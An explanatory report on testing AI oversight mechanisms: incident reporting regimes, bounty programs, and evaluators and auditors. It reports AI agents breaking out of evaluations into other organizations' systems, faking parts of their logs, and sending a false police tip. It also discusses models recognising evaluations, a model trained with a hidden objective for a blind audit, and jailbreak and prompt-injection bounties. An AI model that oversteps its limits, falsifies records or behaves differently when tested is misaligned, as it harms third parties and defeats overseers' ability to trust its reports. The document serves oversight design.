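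The delays began at different points in the reporting chain. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and kept investigating, so a deadline would have helped. In another case that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would have shortened that delay by at most a few days. Testers should record when each incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the company reported it, because the remedy depends on which gap is longest.

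### Estimating how much goes unreported

When legislators asked Snow in August whether California's portal had received any reports, he described his office's work with OpenAI and Anthropic but gave no number. Even a number would have been hard to interpret, since zero reports could mean that no reportable incidents happened, that companies failed to notice incidents, or that they noticed incidents but did not report them.

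Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake, also works with two lists of incidents. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and fish again. They use the share of marked fish in the second catch to estimate what share of all the fish they caught the first time.

Suppose that companies report 40 events in a year. Researchers who haven't seen those reports search press articles, court records and victims' announcements, and find 60 events. If 12 events are on both lists, officials knew about 12 of the researchers' 60, or a fifth. If they also knew about a fifth of all events, the total was

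40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200.

The two lists together contain 88 different events, so about 112 are on neither. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on an overlap of only 12 events, which could have been larger or smaller by chance. Officials might have seen anywhere from 11% to 32% of events, which would put the total between about 120 and 370.

The calculation assumes that events on one list are no more likely than other events to appear on the second. This is often false. A dramatic break-in attracts journalists and also pushes the company to report it, so dramatic events tend to appear on both lists while obscure ones appear on neither. This inflates the overlap, which makes the estimated total too low.

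The error can be enormous. Imagine that there were really 1,000 events, of which 100 were conspicuous and 900 obscure.

| | Total | Official reports | Found by researchers | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 28 | 42 | 11.8 |
| Obscure | 900 | 12 | 18 | 0.2 |
| All events | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 12 |

The lists have the same sizes and overlap as before, but officials saw only 4% of events instead of 20%. If researchers could tell conspicuous events from obscure ones, they could estimate each group separately and add the results. A third list, perhaps from whistleblowers, would help them check whether the other two are independent.

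Dependence can also shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high, for example if a company thinks it needn't report an event that newspapers have already covered. Clerical mistakes have the same effect, since two descriptions of one event may look like two events. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so researchers would have to give their list to Cal OES, or to an auditor with access to the reports, to find the overlap.

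No calculation can recover events that had no chance of reaching either list. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the same hearing that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems. An evaluation partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic already had the evidence in its records, but nobody had looked for it.

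An oversight body could therefore build its second list from companies' logs. A small random sample would work poorly, because a reviewer who read 5% of those 141,000 logs would have only a 14% chance of seeing any of the three cases. It would be better to search every log automatically for signs of trouble, such as a connection to an outside computer, and have people read the flagged logs, plus a sample of the rest to check the search. Since OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs, reviewers would need records that agents can't alter, such as those kept by network equipment.

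### What hospitals and airlines have learned

American hospitals offer the best measurements of how much an incident reporting system misses. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services took a random sample of Medicare patients who had left the hospital in October 2008, and doctors read their medical records to find cases where treatment had harmed them. Investigators then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system contained those cases. The systems had captured about 14% of them, according to the inspector general's 2012 report.

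A later review, published in 2025 and based on patients from October 2018, found that hospitals had captured about half. The two reviews may not have counted the same kinds of records, so their figures give a range rather than a trend. But both figures came from reading the underlying records, which avoids the assumptions of capture-recapture.

The reasons behind the 14% may be more useful to an AI office than the figure itself. Staff had not regarded 62% of the harmful events as reportable, and a better form or a larger fine would have done little to change that. Another 25% were of a type that staff usually reported but this time had not. AI companies have fewer staff to train than a hospital system, but their engineers must apply a definition of a reportable event that lawyers find difficult.

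Aviation makes it safer for people to report incidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System and had NASA run it, because NASA couldn't punish anyone. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA a description of what went wrong, and its analysts remove the names before sharing it. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. Accidents and crimes are excluded. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

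These reports show what can go wrong, but not how often. Reporting is voluntary and nobody knows the total number of incidents, so an increase in reports might reflect more danger or more willingness to report. The same ambiguity would affect any ranking of AI developers based on such reports.

Anonymity would be harder to provide for AI incident reports than for aviation reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting systems in nine industries and treats the anonymity of reporters as a basic design choice. NASA's aviation reporting system can hide one pilot among many thousands, but removing a developer's name from a report about a frontier model conceals little because only a handful of companies train such models. Anonymity could still protect individual engineers, since one of several hundred people at a company is harder to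 identify.

### Testing the office that receives the reports

The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, among the choices California has to make early. Snow told legislators in August, seven months after the law took effect, that his office was still writing its standard procedures for AI incidents. An office at this stage can test its procedures while they are still easy to change.

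A useful planted report would contain as little as the law permits. On California's brief form, a developer could give a true but nearly useless account of the Hugging Face break-in by writing only that agents under internal evaluation had reached a third party's systems and that the developer had stopped the evaluation.

Testers give the official this thin report and ask ten questions about the event. Arnold and Llerena's article suggests good ones, such as how the company detected the breach, how hard the agents' confinement was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, and whether any harm was continuing. The official can answer almost none at first. The testers then record which facts the official asks for, how long the replies take, and how many questions the official can answer a week later. The office needs stronger powers if the official asks good questions and a company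 player lawfully declines to answer, but better training or more time if the official never asks.

The office should also be able to connect two reports about the same event. In July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI had the logs of the agents responsible. Testers could submit a fake victim's report through the public channel and a fake developer's report through the official one, with different dates and wording, and see whether anyone notices that they match. Cal OES doesn't have to review reports from the public, so the victim's report could go unread.

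Australia's experience suggests also testing whether a warning sent to the wrong address reaches the right person. A company that doesn't know whom to contact may write to any inbox it can find. Testers can send the same short warning, labeled as a test, to the office's general inbox, press office and switchboard, and time how long each takes to pass it on. Running this test once a quarter would take a few hours.

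Testers can check whether a report's wording affects its priority by writing two versions of a report on the same event. A calm version might mention "unplanned network activity", while a dramatic one describes rogue agents. Each official rates only one version, assigned at random. If the calm version gets a much lower priority, companies can easily draw attention away from bad news without lying.

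### Repairs to the reporting rules

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, in which Zaheed Kara recommends that companies report near misses and that the reporting duty cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. California's duty already covers internal use in principle, since the reporting form includes a question about it. This change therefore matters most if lawmakers also remove the requirement that actual harm occur.

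GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face could tell that an agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs, show that they had made them, and share the lessons with the industry. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbor for candid early reports. The pilot could be a randomized experiment if half the developers, chosen at random, received the protection first, though with so few companies only a large effect would be detectable.

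OpenAI asked California for a narrower change in August, in the last days of the legislative session. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

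In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and assigned a Department of War official to design a process. Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so it is uncertain whether this demand is legally binding. The day after the official was appointed, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

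Hoefer explains that those practices define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

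The entries below apply each proposed definition to the same events, using the facts that the companies have disclosed. The results show how much the proposals differ.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Only if confidential data was at risk | Probably |
| Visa forms | No | No | Probably |
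| False tip to police | No | No | Probably |

OpenAI's wording fits the incident that had just embarrassed it, but would miss an agent that misleads the police without hacking anything. A legislature that amends a law after one famous event can easily make the same mistake, and testing the new wording against a varied list of incidents is a quick way to notice it.

The federal wording covers more, but it is voluntary. California might be able to give it legal force by designating it as equivalent to SB 53's reporting rules. A developer that chose to follow the federal wording and then failed to comply would violate state law. But developers could choose to keep following the state's rules instead, so designation would mainly bind those that opted for the federal wording.

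California's built-in review may not fix the threshold either. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

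### The case for a narrow duty

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident to the state. This is reasonable for an emergency office, because AI companies have phishing attacks and lost laptops like any other company, and most of these incidents reveal nothing about their models.

The main drawback of a wider reporting duty is the time it takes to read the reports. Suppose a narrow rule produces 30 reports a year, of which 10 are serious, and staff recognize all 10. A rule that includes near misses produces 2,000 reports, of which 20 are serious. At two hours each, reading them takes 4,000 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. If staff recognize 90% of the serious reports and wrongly escalate 5% of the others, they escalate 18 serious events and 99 harmless ones. The office finds eight additional serious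 events, but about 85% of its investigations are of harmless ones. If the volume exhausted staff so much that they recognized fewer than half of the serious reports, they would have found more under the narrow rule.

Companies may also report defensively, sending in everything to avoid blame for leaving something out. American banks must report suspicious transactions and face heavy fines if they fail to, and in 2023 they and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports. In a 2011 model by the economist Előd Takáts, when the fines for not reporting are too high, banks report transactions they don't really suspect, and the authorities can no longer tell which reports matter. New York's fines for AI developers are far smaller, so the immediate danger there is probably that developers won't report incidents, but a legislature that raised the fines steeply while widening the definition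 of an incident could cause defensive reporting there too.

A candid report can also be used as evidence against the company that wrote it. Hoefer notes that it may record what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A company might respond by writing vague reports or searching its logs less thoroughly. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it chose to look. Any rule a state adopts should avoid leaving a company that searches worse off than one that doesn't.

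One competitor, Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said that OpenAI's proposals would raise costs for smaller developers and protect established ones, though he accepted that the proposed protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). His objection applies more to constant monitoring than to reporting, since a short notice costs much less than a security team.

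*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file. It also recommends extending the reporting duty to businesses that deploy agents, which OpenAI's proposal does not do. The developer of a freely downloadable model can't see what happens after someone downloads it, so a rule that applies only to developers will miss incidents that occur after download, however low its reporting threshold is.

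The burden of incident reporting depends largely on how the duty is designed. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, with a fuller report once the emergency is over or if officials ask for one. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could combine and anonymize some of them. An office could then count near misses without opening a file on each.

Before choosing between these versions, a state can measure the burden of each. It could ask several developers to apply each draft definition to their records from the last three months, count the resulting reports, and have an outsider check a sample of the events they left out. Officials would then sort a mixture of those reports in the hours they have available. If the wider definition captures serious events that the narrow one misses, and staff can still find them among the other reports, the objection about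 overload does not hold for that definition and that office.

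## Testing bounty programs

Even a broad duty to report incidents works only if the company notices them and tells the truth. A bounty gives other people a reason to look for them. Software companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their products, some regulators pay whistleblowers who report violations, and governments have paid people to remove harms such as vermin or a polluting gas.

How people cheat a bounty program depends on what they are paid for. People paid to catch rats can breed more of them, and people paid to find flaws can submit hundreds of invented ones. Whistleblowers are usually paid only after the regulator has won the case, so invented tips earn nothing, though officials still have to read them. Testers should therefore start by identifying exactly what triggers the payment.

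### What AI companies pay for

The May 2026 rules for Anthropic's security bounty cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. A finder has to demonstrate a working attack, and only the first person to report a flaw gets the reward. The rules exclude anything involving what the models write, including jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Finders can email those to a separate address.

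Anthropic also takes reports of jailbreaks that get its Claude Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. In the post introducing this program, Anthropic did not promise payment but proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to obtain and use.

OpenAI has three bounty programs. One, for security flaws, pays up to $100,000, five times the earlier maximum, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added another, the Safety Bug Bounty, for problems that aren't ordinary security flaws, such as text planted by an attacker that hijacks someone's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The Safety Bug Bounty also accepts reports of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information, SecurityWeek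 reported, but it excludes jailbreaks.

The third program is private and pays for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Under the spring rules in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, a winner needed one prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions without triggering moderation. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which in the spring covered all their prompts, findings and communications. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar contest that offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system.

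In all these programs, finders report to the company whose product has the flaw. An oversight body learns of the finding only if the company or the finder passes it on. SB 53 protects employees who warn the state, but a bounty hunter isn't an employee. One who has signed OpenAI's agreement may be afraid to contact a regulator.

### Findings that the rules leave out

OpenAI's safety bounty accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes attacks that would be dangerous in practice. An attack that works 5% of the time will hijack about 50 agents if it is tried on 1,000. The company could instead ask people who report an attack to state its success rate, then run the attack 100 times itself and base the reward on the result.

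Finders also need to know that nobody will prosecute or sue them. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer use the main federal hacking law to charge security researchers who act in good faith. CyberScoop reports that HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, has tried to get industry to offer similar protection to people who study AI systems. HackerOne's standard terms have covered AI research since January 2026, but they help a finder only if the company being tested has adopted them. Anthropic promises not to sue finders who made a good-faith effort to follow the rules, but it alone decides whether they did (in its "sole determination"), even when they have just exposed one of its weaknesses.

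A dispute in October 2026 showed how this can go wrong. Cathedral is a security startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. It said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through other companies' business software. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, writes that the agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to a draft report that the *Washington Post* had seen.

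Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held business contacts and basic user account records. It said they had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had shut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty's rules by not disclosing everything it had done.

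Cathedral answered that it had followed best practice and kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Post*'s story. Anthropic thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed the report at the *Post*'s invitation, considered the problem significant. He said that every company struggles to control outside software, but that Anthropic could have done better.

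Each company had something to gain from its version of events, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. The 12 hours and the several days may both be accurate, because they describe different attempts. Outsiders can't check how much the agents opened. Anthropic's rules allow a finder to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists, and forbid reading messages except by accident. Neither side can prove its case in public without a record of what the agents did. The rules already require finders to label their requests with their HackerOne name. A bounty platform could also route finders' traffic through a recorder that neither side controls.

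The rules also offer little for the kind of weakness that Cathedral used. When an outside supplier fixes a flaw in coordination with Anthropic, the company may choose to pay the finder $100. A professional expecting that amount would probably look elsewhere.

Some exclusions make sense even though they leave out serious threats. Anthropic won't reward breaking into its offices, tricking its staff, or attacks that involve an insider, because no company wants strangers bribing its employees to win a bounty. But spies can use all of these methods. Yildirim mentions a former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a restricted conference room. An oversight body should not treat a year with few or no successful bounty claims as evidence that a company could stop this kind of attack.

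### Paying people to make the problem worse

In 1902, the French colonial government in Hanoi offered a cent for every rat's tail because it feared plague. According to the historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial records, officials soon noticed live rats without tails, because some catchers were cutting off the tails and releasing the animals to breed. Inspectors also discovered people raising rats on the edge of the city, and the government ended the bounty.

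In a better-known story, Indians bred cobras to collect a British bounty in Delhi. The economist Horst Siebert made it famous in 2001 by naming the "cobra effect" after it. The evidence for this story is much weaker, and historians have found no firm record of the scheme from the time.

The modern case of HFC-23 is better documented than either. This greenhouse gas is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a factory in a developing country earned 11,700 carbon credits for destroying a ton of it, because a ton was supposed to warm the climate as much as 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. At €10 a credit, that came to €117,000, far more than it cost to destroy the gas. Michael Wara, a researcher at Stanford, calculated in 2007 that factories could earn nearly twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

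The scheme's designers foresaw the danger and limited how much waste gas could earn credits. Such limits didn't hold under a related scheme in Russia. In 2015, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss showed that every project there that destroyed HFC-23 or another potent gas, SF₆, raised its production of waste gas to record levels once the additional gas could earn credits. The European Union had stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

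If a state paid AI developers for each dangerous behavior they removed, developers would have an incentive to leave in behaviors they knew how to remove, so they could be paid for removing them later. An ordinary flaw bounty is safer because the company that made the flaw pays the reward. An employee could still hide a flaw and tell a friend where to look. If public money funded the rewards, the company itself could do this.

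### Too many claims to read

Reporting a flaw that doesn't exist takes even less work than creating a real one. The volunteers who maintain curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in billions of devices, started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. They eventually paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Then people began using language models to write reports that looked expert but described nonexistent flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said the share of reports describing real flaws fell from above 15% to below 5% in 2025.

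LWN lists the remedies Stenberg tried. He used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them did little because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat. In January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports, though it still accepts them.

Larger organizations have had the same trouble. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting one category of reports in its bounty program for open-source software after a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

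Even competent reviewers can accept more false claims than real ones when most claims are false. Suppose a program receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are real. Reviewers accept 18 of the real claims (90%) and 49 of the 980 false ones (5%). Only 27% of the 67 accepted claims are real. If the sponsor pays $5,000 for each accepted claim, it spends $245,000 on flaws that don't exist.

A deposit discourages people from filing claims they know are weak. With a $5,000 reward and a 5% chance of fooling the reviewers, a person who files a worthless claim makes $250 on average, and a language model can write the claim for almost nothing. If the sponsor takes a $300 deposit and keeps it when it rejects a claim, that person instead loses $35 on average. For a finder with a 90% chance of success, the deposit only lowers the expected gain from $4,500 to $4,470. Deposits like this are a standard way in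 mechanism design to make people reveal what they know.

A reputation rule gives priority to people who have filed good reports before, and a filter rejects any claim whose demonstration doesn't work on a clean copy of the software. The table shows the effect of each remedy under the following assumptions. The deposit deters 90% of false claims and 10% of real ones. Under the reputation rule, the sponsor reads only the 100 claims filed by finders with a good record, which include 12 of the real ones. The filter rejects 95% of false claims and 5% of real ones.

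| Rule | Claims to review | Real claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Deposit | 116 | 16.2 | 4.9 | 77% |
| Reputation | 100 | 10.8 | 4.4 | 71% |
| Filter | 68 | 17.1 | 2.5 | 87% |

The filter performs best here, but the false claims that get through it are probably the most convincing ones. If reviewers accepted 30% of these false claims instead of 5%, the share of real claims would fall to 54%. A filter is also harder to build for AI behavior than for software, because a model may respond differently each time and the company may have changed it since the finder's test.

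The deposit doesn't deter people who believe a language model when it tells them they found a serious flaw, and it may keep out a talented student with no money. It also gives the sponsor a reason to reject valid claims, unless lost deposits go to somebody else. The reputation rule misses the most real flaws, all of them reported by newcomers. A sponsor could recover some by also reading a random sample of newcomers' claims.

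### What whistleblower awards add

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays for information about violations. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

The SEC pays only for successful cases, which keeps it from rewarding false claims but doesn't stop people from filing them. In fiscal year 2024, it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The SEC can permanently bar people who repeatedly file frivolous applications for awards.

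Some evidence suggests that rewards lead people to disclose information. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large corporate frauds in the United States and found that employees exposed 41% of them in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare employees can often sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The industries differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The 2010 law that created the SEC program exposed some companies to whistleblower rewards for the first time, while state laws had already exposed others to similar rewards. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared the two groups and estimated that the 2010 law reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

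The SEC's formula would not transfer easily to AI. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so a whistleblower would get at most 30% of that, or $300,000. Under the SEC's threshold they would get nothing, because the sanctions must exceed $1 million. An engineer at a leading AI company may earn more than $300,000 in a year and would be risking a career. A state that wanted such tips would need either larger fines or a reward that doesn't depend on them. A reward tied to the fine can also tempt a whistleblower to wait while the violation grows, which is why the SEC may reduce an award for unreasonable delay.

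One SEC rule would be easier to copy. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC. An AI law could give bounty hunters the same right to approach an oversight body.

### Testing a program before relying on it

An oversight body may want to count a developer's bounty program as evidence of safety. With written consent from the developer's senior managers and the bounty platform, it can test whether finders look in the right places, whether reviewers judge their reports correctly, and whether anyone can profit without making the product safer.

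To test the bounty hunters, engineers hide ten known flaws in a copy of the product that contains only invented data, and the developer opens the copy to them for a month. One flaw works only 5% of the time, one is in a supplier's software, and one is outside the program's scope. Bounty hunters receive the normal reward for planted flaws, since they did the work. If they report six and reviewers accept five, the program has missed five flaws. Nobody found four of those, so better reviewers would have caught only one more.

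Testing the reviewers requires a larger sample. Testers can file 30 true claims, 60 false ones and 10 duplicates over several months, some through established accounts and others through new ones. If the reviewers accept all 30 true claims, that would suggest a miss rate below about 10%. A few other claims should describe new flaws that resemble old ones, because a company can avoid paying for a new flaw by calling it a duplicate. Anthropic warns that it will probably close many reports about one weakness in its coding tool as duplicates while it works on a broader repair. That may be fair, but checking requires access to the earlier reports and the planned repair.

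Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, which an automatic reply could satisfy. Testers should also time the reviewers' decision, the payment and the repair. For serious flaws, they should record whether and when the oversight body found out.

A red team then tries to make money without improving safety. It can split one flaw into five reports, submit fake reports written by a language model, withhold a flaw until the reward rises, or recruit an employee who agrees in advance to play a corrupt insider. The team keeps its winnings up to a limit, so it has a reason to try hard. A suitable standard is that the program passes if the team spends more than it earns.

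A second red team plays a developer that wants to look open while learning, paying and revealing as little as possible. The team may use only powers that the program's published terms give the sponsor, such as narrowing the scope, lowering a flaw's severity or refusing permission to publish. The testers give it reports of the ten planted flaws and count how many it can reject or keep secret without breaking a rule. If it can reject or keep secret seven of them, a low number of published flaws is almost no evidence that the developer's products are safe.

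## Testing evaluators and auditors

Bounty hunters can test only what a developer lets them attack, so oversight bodies also rely on evaluators and auditors, who can see more of the developer's internal workings. When evaluators and auditors find nothing wrong, there may be no problem, or they may have missed one.

Suppose one developer in five is seriously violating its own safety framework, and auditors raise no false alarms. If an auditor catches 90% of such violations, a developer with a clean report still has about a 2% chance of being in violation. If the auditor catches only 20%, that chance is about 17%. The two reports could be identical, so an oversight body needs to know the auditor's miss rate. It can learn this only by planting something for the auditor to find or by repeating the auditor's work.

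### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors took place in Gujarat, a state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent their readings to the plant and the regulator.

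Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

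The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat checks | Almost none | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, unannounced |
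| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit |

The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same spots as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. They never audited these plants, so they had no clients to please. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

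Near the end of the trial, the colleges took readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' reports falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, perhaps because an implausibly clean plant would have attracted attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

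Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported more truthfully at the plants where it had been assigned at random and someone might check its readings. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from an honest reading because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. Better auditing might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored the reports.

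The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant could bribe a randomly assigned auditor if there were no repeat checks, and auditors who faced repeat checks but weren't randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency because it would bring in clients. Gujarat's regulator made random assignment part of its permanent rules in 2015.

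The colleges could check an auditor by comparing two numbers for the same chimney. Checking an AI auditor is harder because the auditor also has to judge whether a risk assessment was adequate, and two competent people may honestly disagree about that.

### Blind samples in crime laboratories

Forensic laboratories test their analysts with samples whose correct answer the testers know. Analysts know that the sample is a test in a declared proficiency test, but in a blind one it is presented to them as an ordinary case.

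Laboratories can perform much better on tests they recognize than on blind ones. In 1985, researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control published a study of 13 laboratories that tested urine for methadone clinics. When the researchers sent blind samples through the clinics, the laboratories' error rates on samples containing cocaine ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests.

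The Houston Forensic Science Center began a large blind testing program in 2015. By the end of 2018, its analysts had completed 901 blind samples and recognized only 51 of them as tests. Over about two and a half years, the center's fingerprint examiners received 376 prints in 144 invented cases. They never matched a print to the wrong person, but when the right person was in the fingerprint database, the search produced that person as a candidate only 42% of the time. A declared test in which examiners compared two prints would not have revealed this problem, because it would have skipped the search.

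Blind tests remain uncommon because they take effort to disguise. In 2014, nearly all publicly funded American crime laboratories used proficiency tests, but only about 10% used blind ones.

An AI evaluator is harder to fool than a fingerprint examiner because it has few clients and knows them well. But a developer could cooperate with the testers by giving the evaluator an altered copy of a model and describing it as an ordinary candidate for release. The oversight body would hold the correct findings in a sealed envelope.

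### Volkswagen and the road test

Unlike fingerprints, some things that evaluators examine can change during the examination. Volkswagen's software could recognize the official American emissions test, which followed a published sequence of speeds on rollers in a laboratory, and it changed how the company's diesel cars ran during testing.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California with emissions-measuring equipment in the back. The group expected to show that American diesels were clean. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The two Volkswagens then passed when California's laboratory tested them on rollers.

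The cheating was hard to explain away because the same cars gave opposite results in two settings. Even so, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that didn't work. It confessed in September 2015, more than a year after the road results appeared, when regulators threatened not to approve its next models.

Recent AI models often consider that they may be under evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a rate of 96% for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. This makes passing a test much weaker evidence that a model will behave well outside tests. If a model behaves well in 1,000 test runs, an evaluator might infer that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one,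 and 40 good runs can't rule out a misbehavior rate as high as 7%. Even those 40 may be doubtful, since a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs something like the road test, such as comparing how the model behaves in the evaluation with records of the same kind of task in everyday use.

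### Looking for a planted flaw

Researchers have started to test AI evaluators on problems with known answers. In a blind auditing exercise, a red team builds a model with a hidden flaw, and other teams examine it without knowing what the flaw is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, ran the best-known exercise and published it in March 2025. The red team trained a model to secretly pursue one objective: writing whatever the automated scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even when the user would want something else. Four teams had three days to investigate how the model behaved and why. The three teams that could inspect the model's internal numbers and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

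Three of the four teams succeeded, but the one that failed had the kind of access outside evaluators often have. Because only one team had that kind of access, the result could easily be luck. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 25% chance that it would be that one. Access to the training data may also have made the task easier than a real audit, because a developer trying to hide a flaw would probably not hand over data that revealed it.

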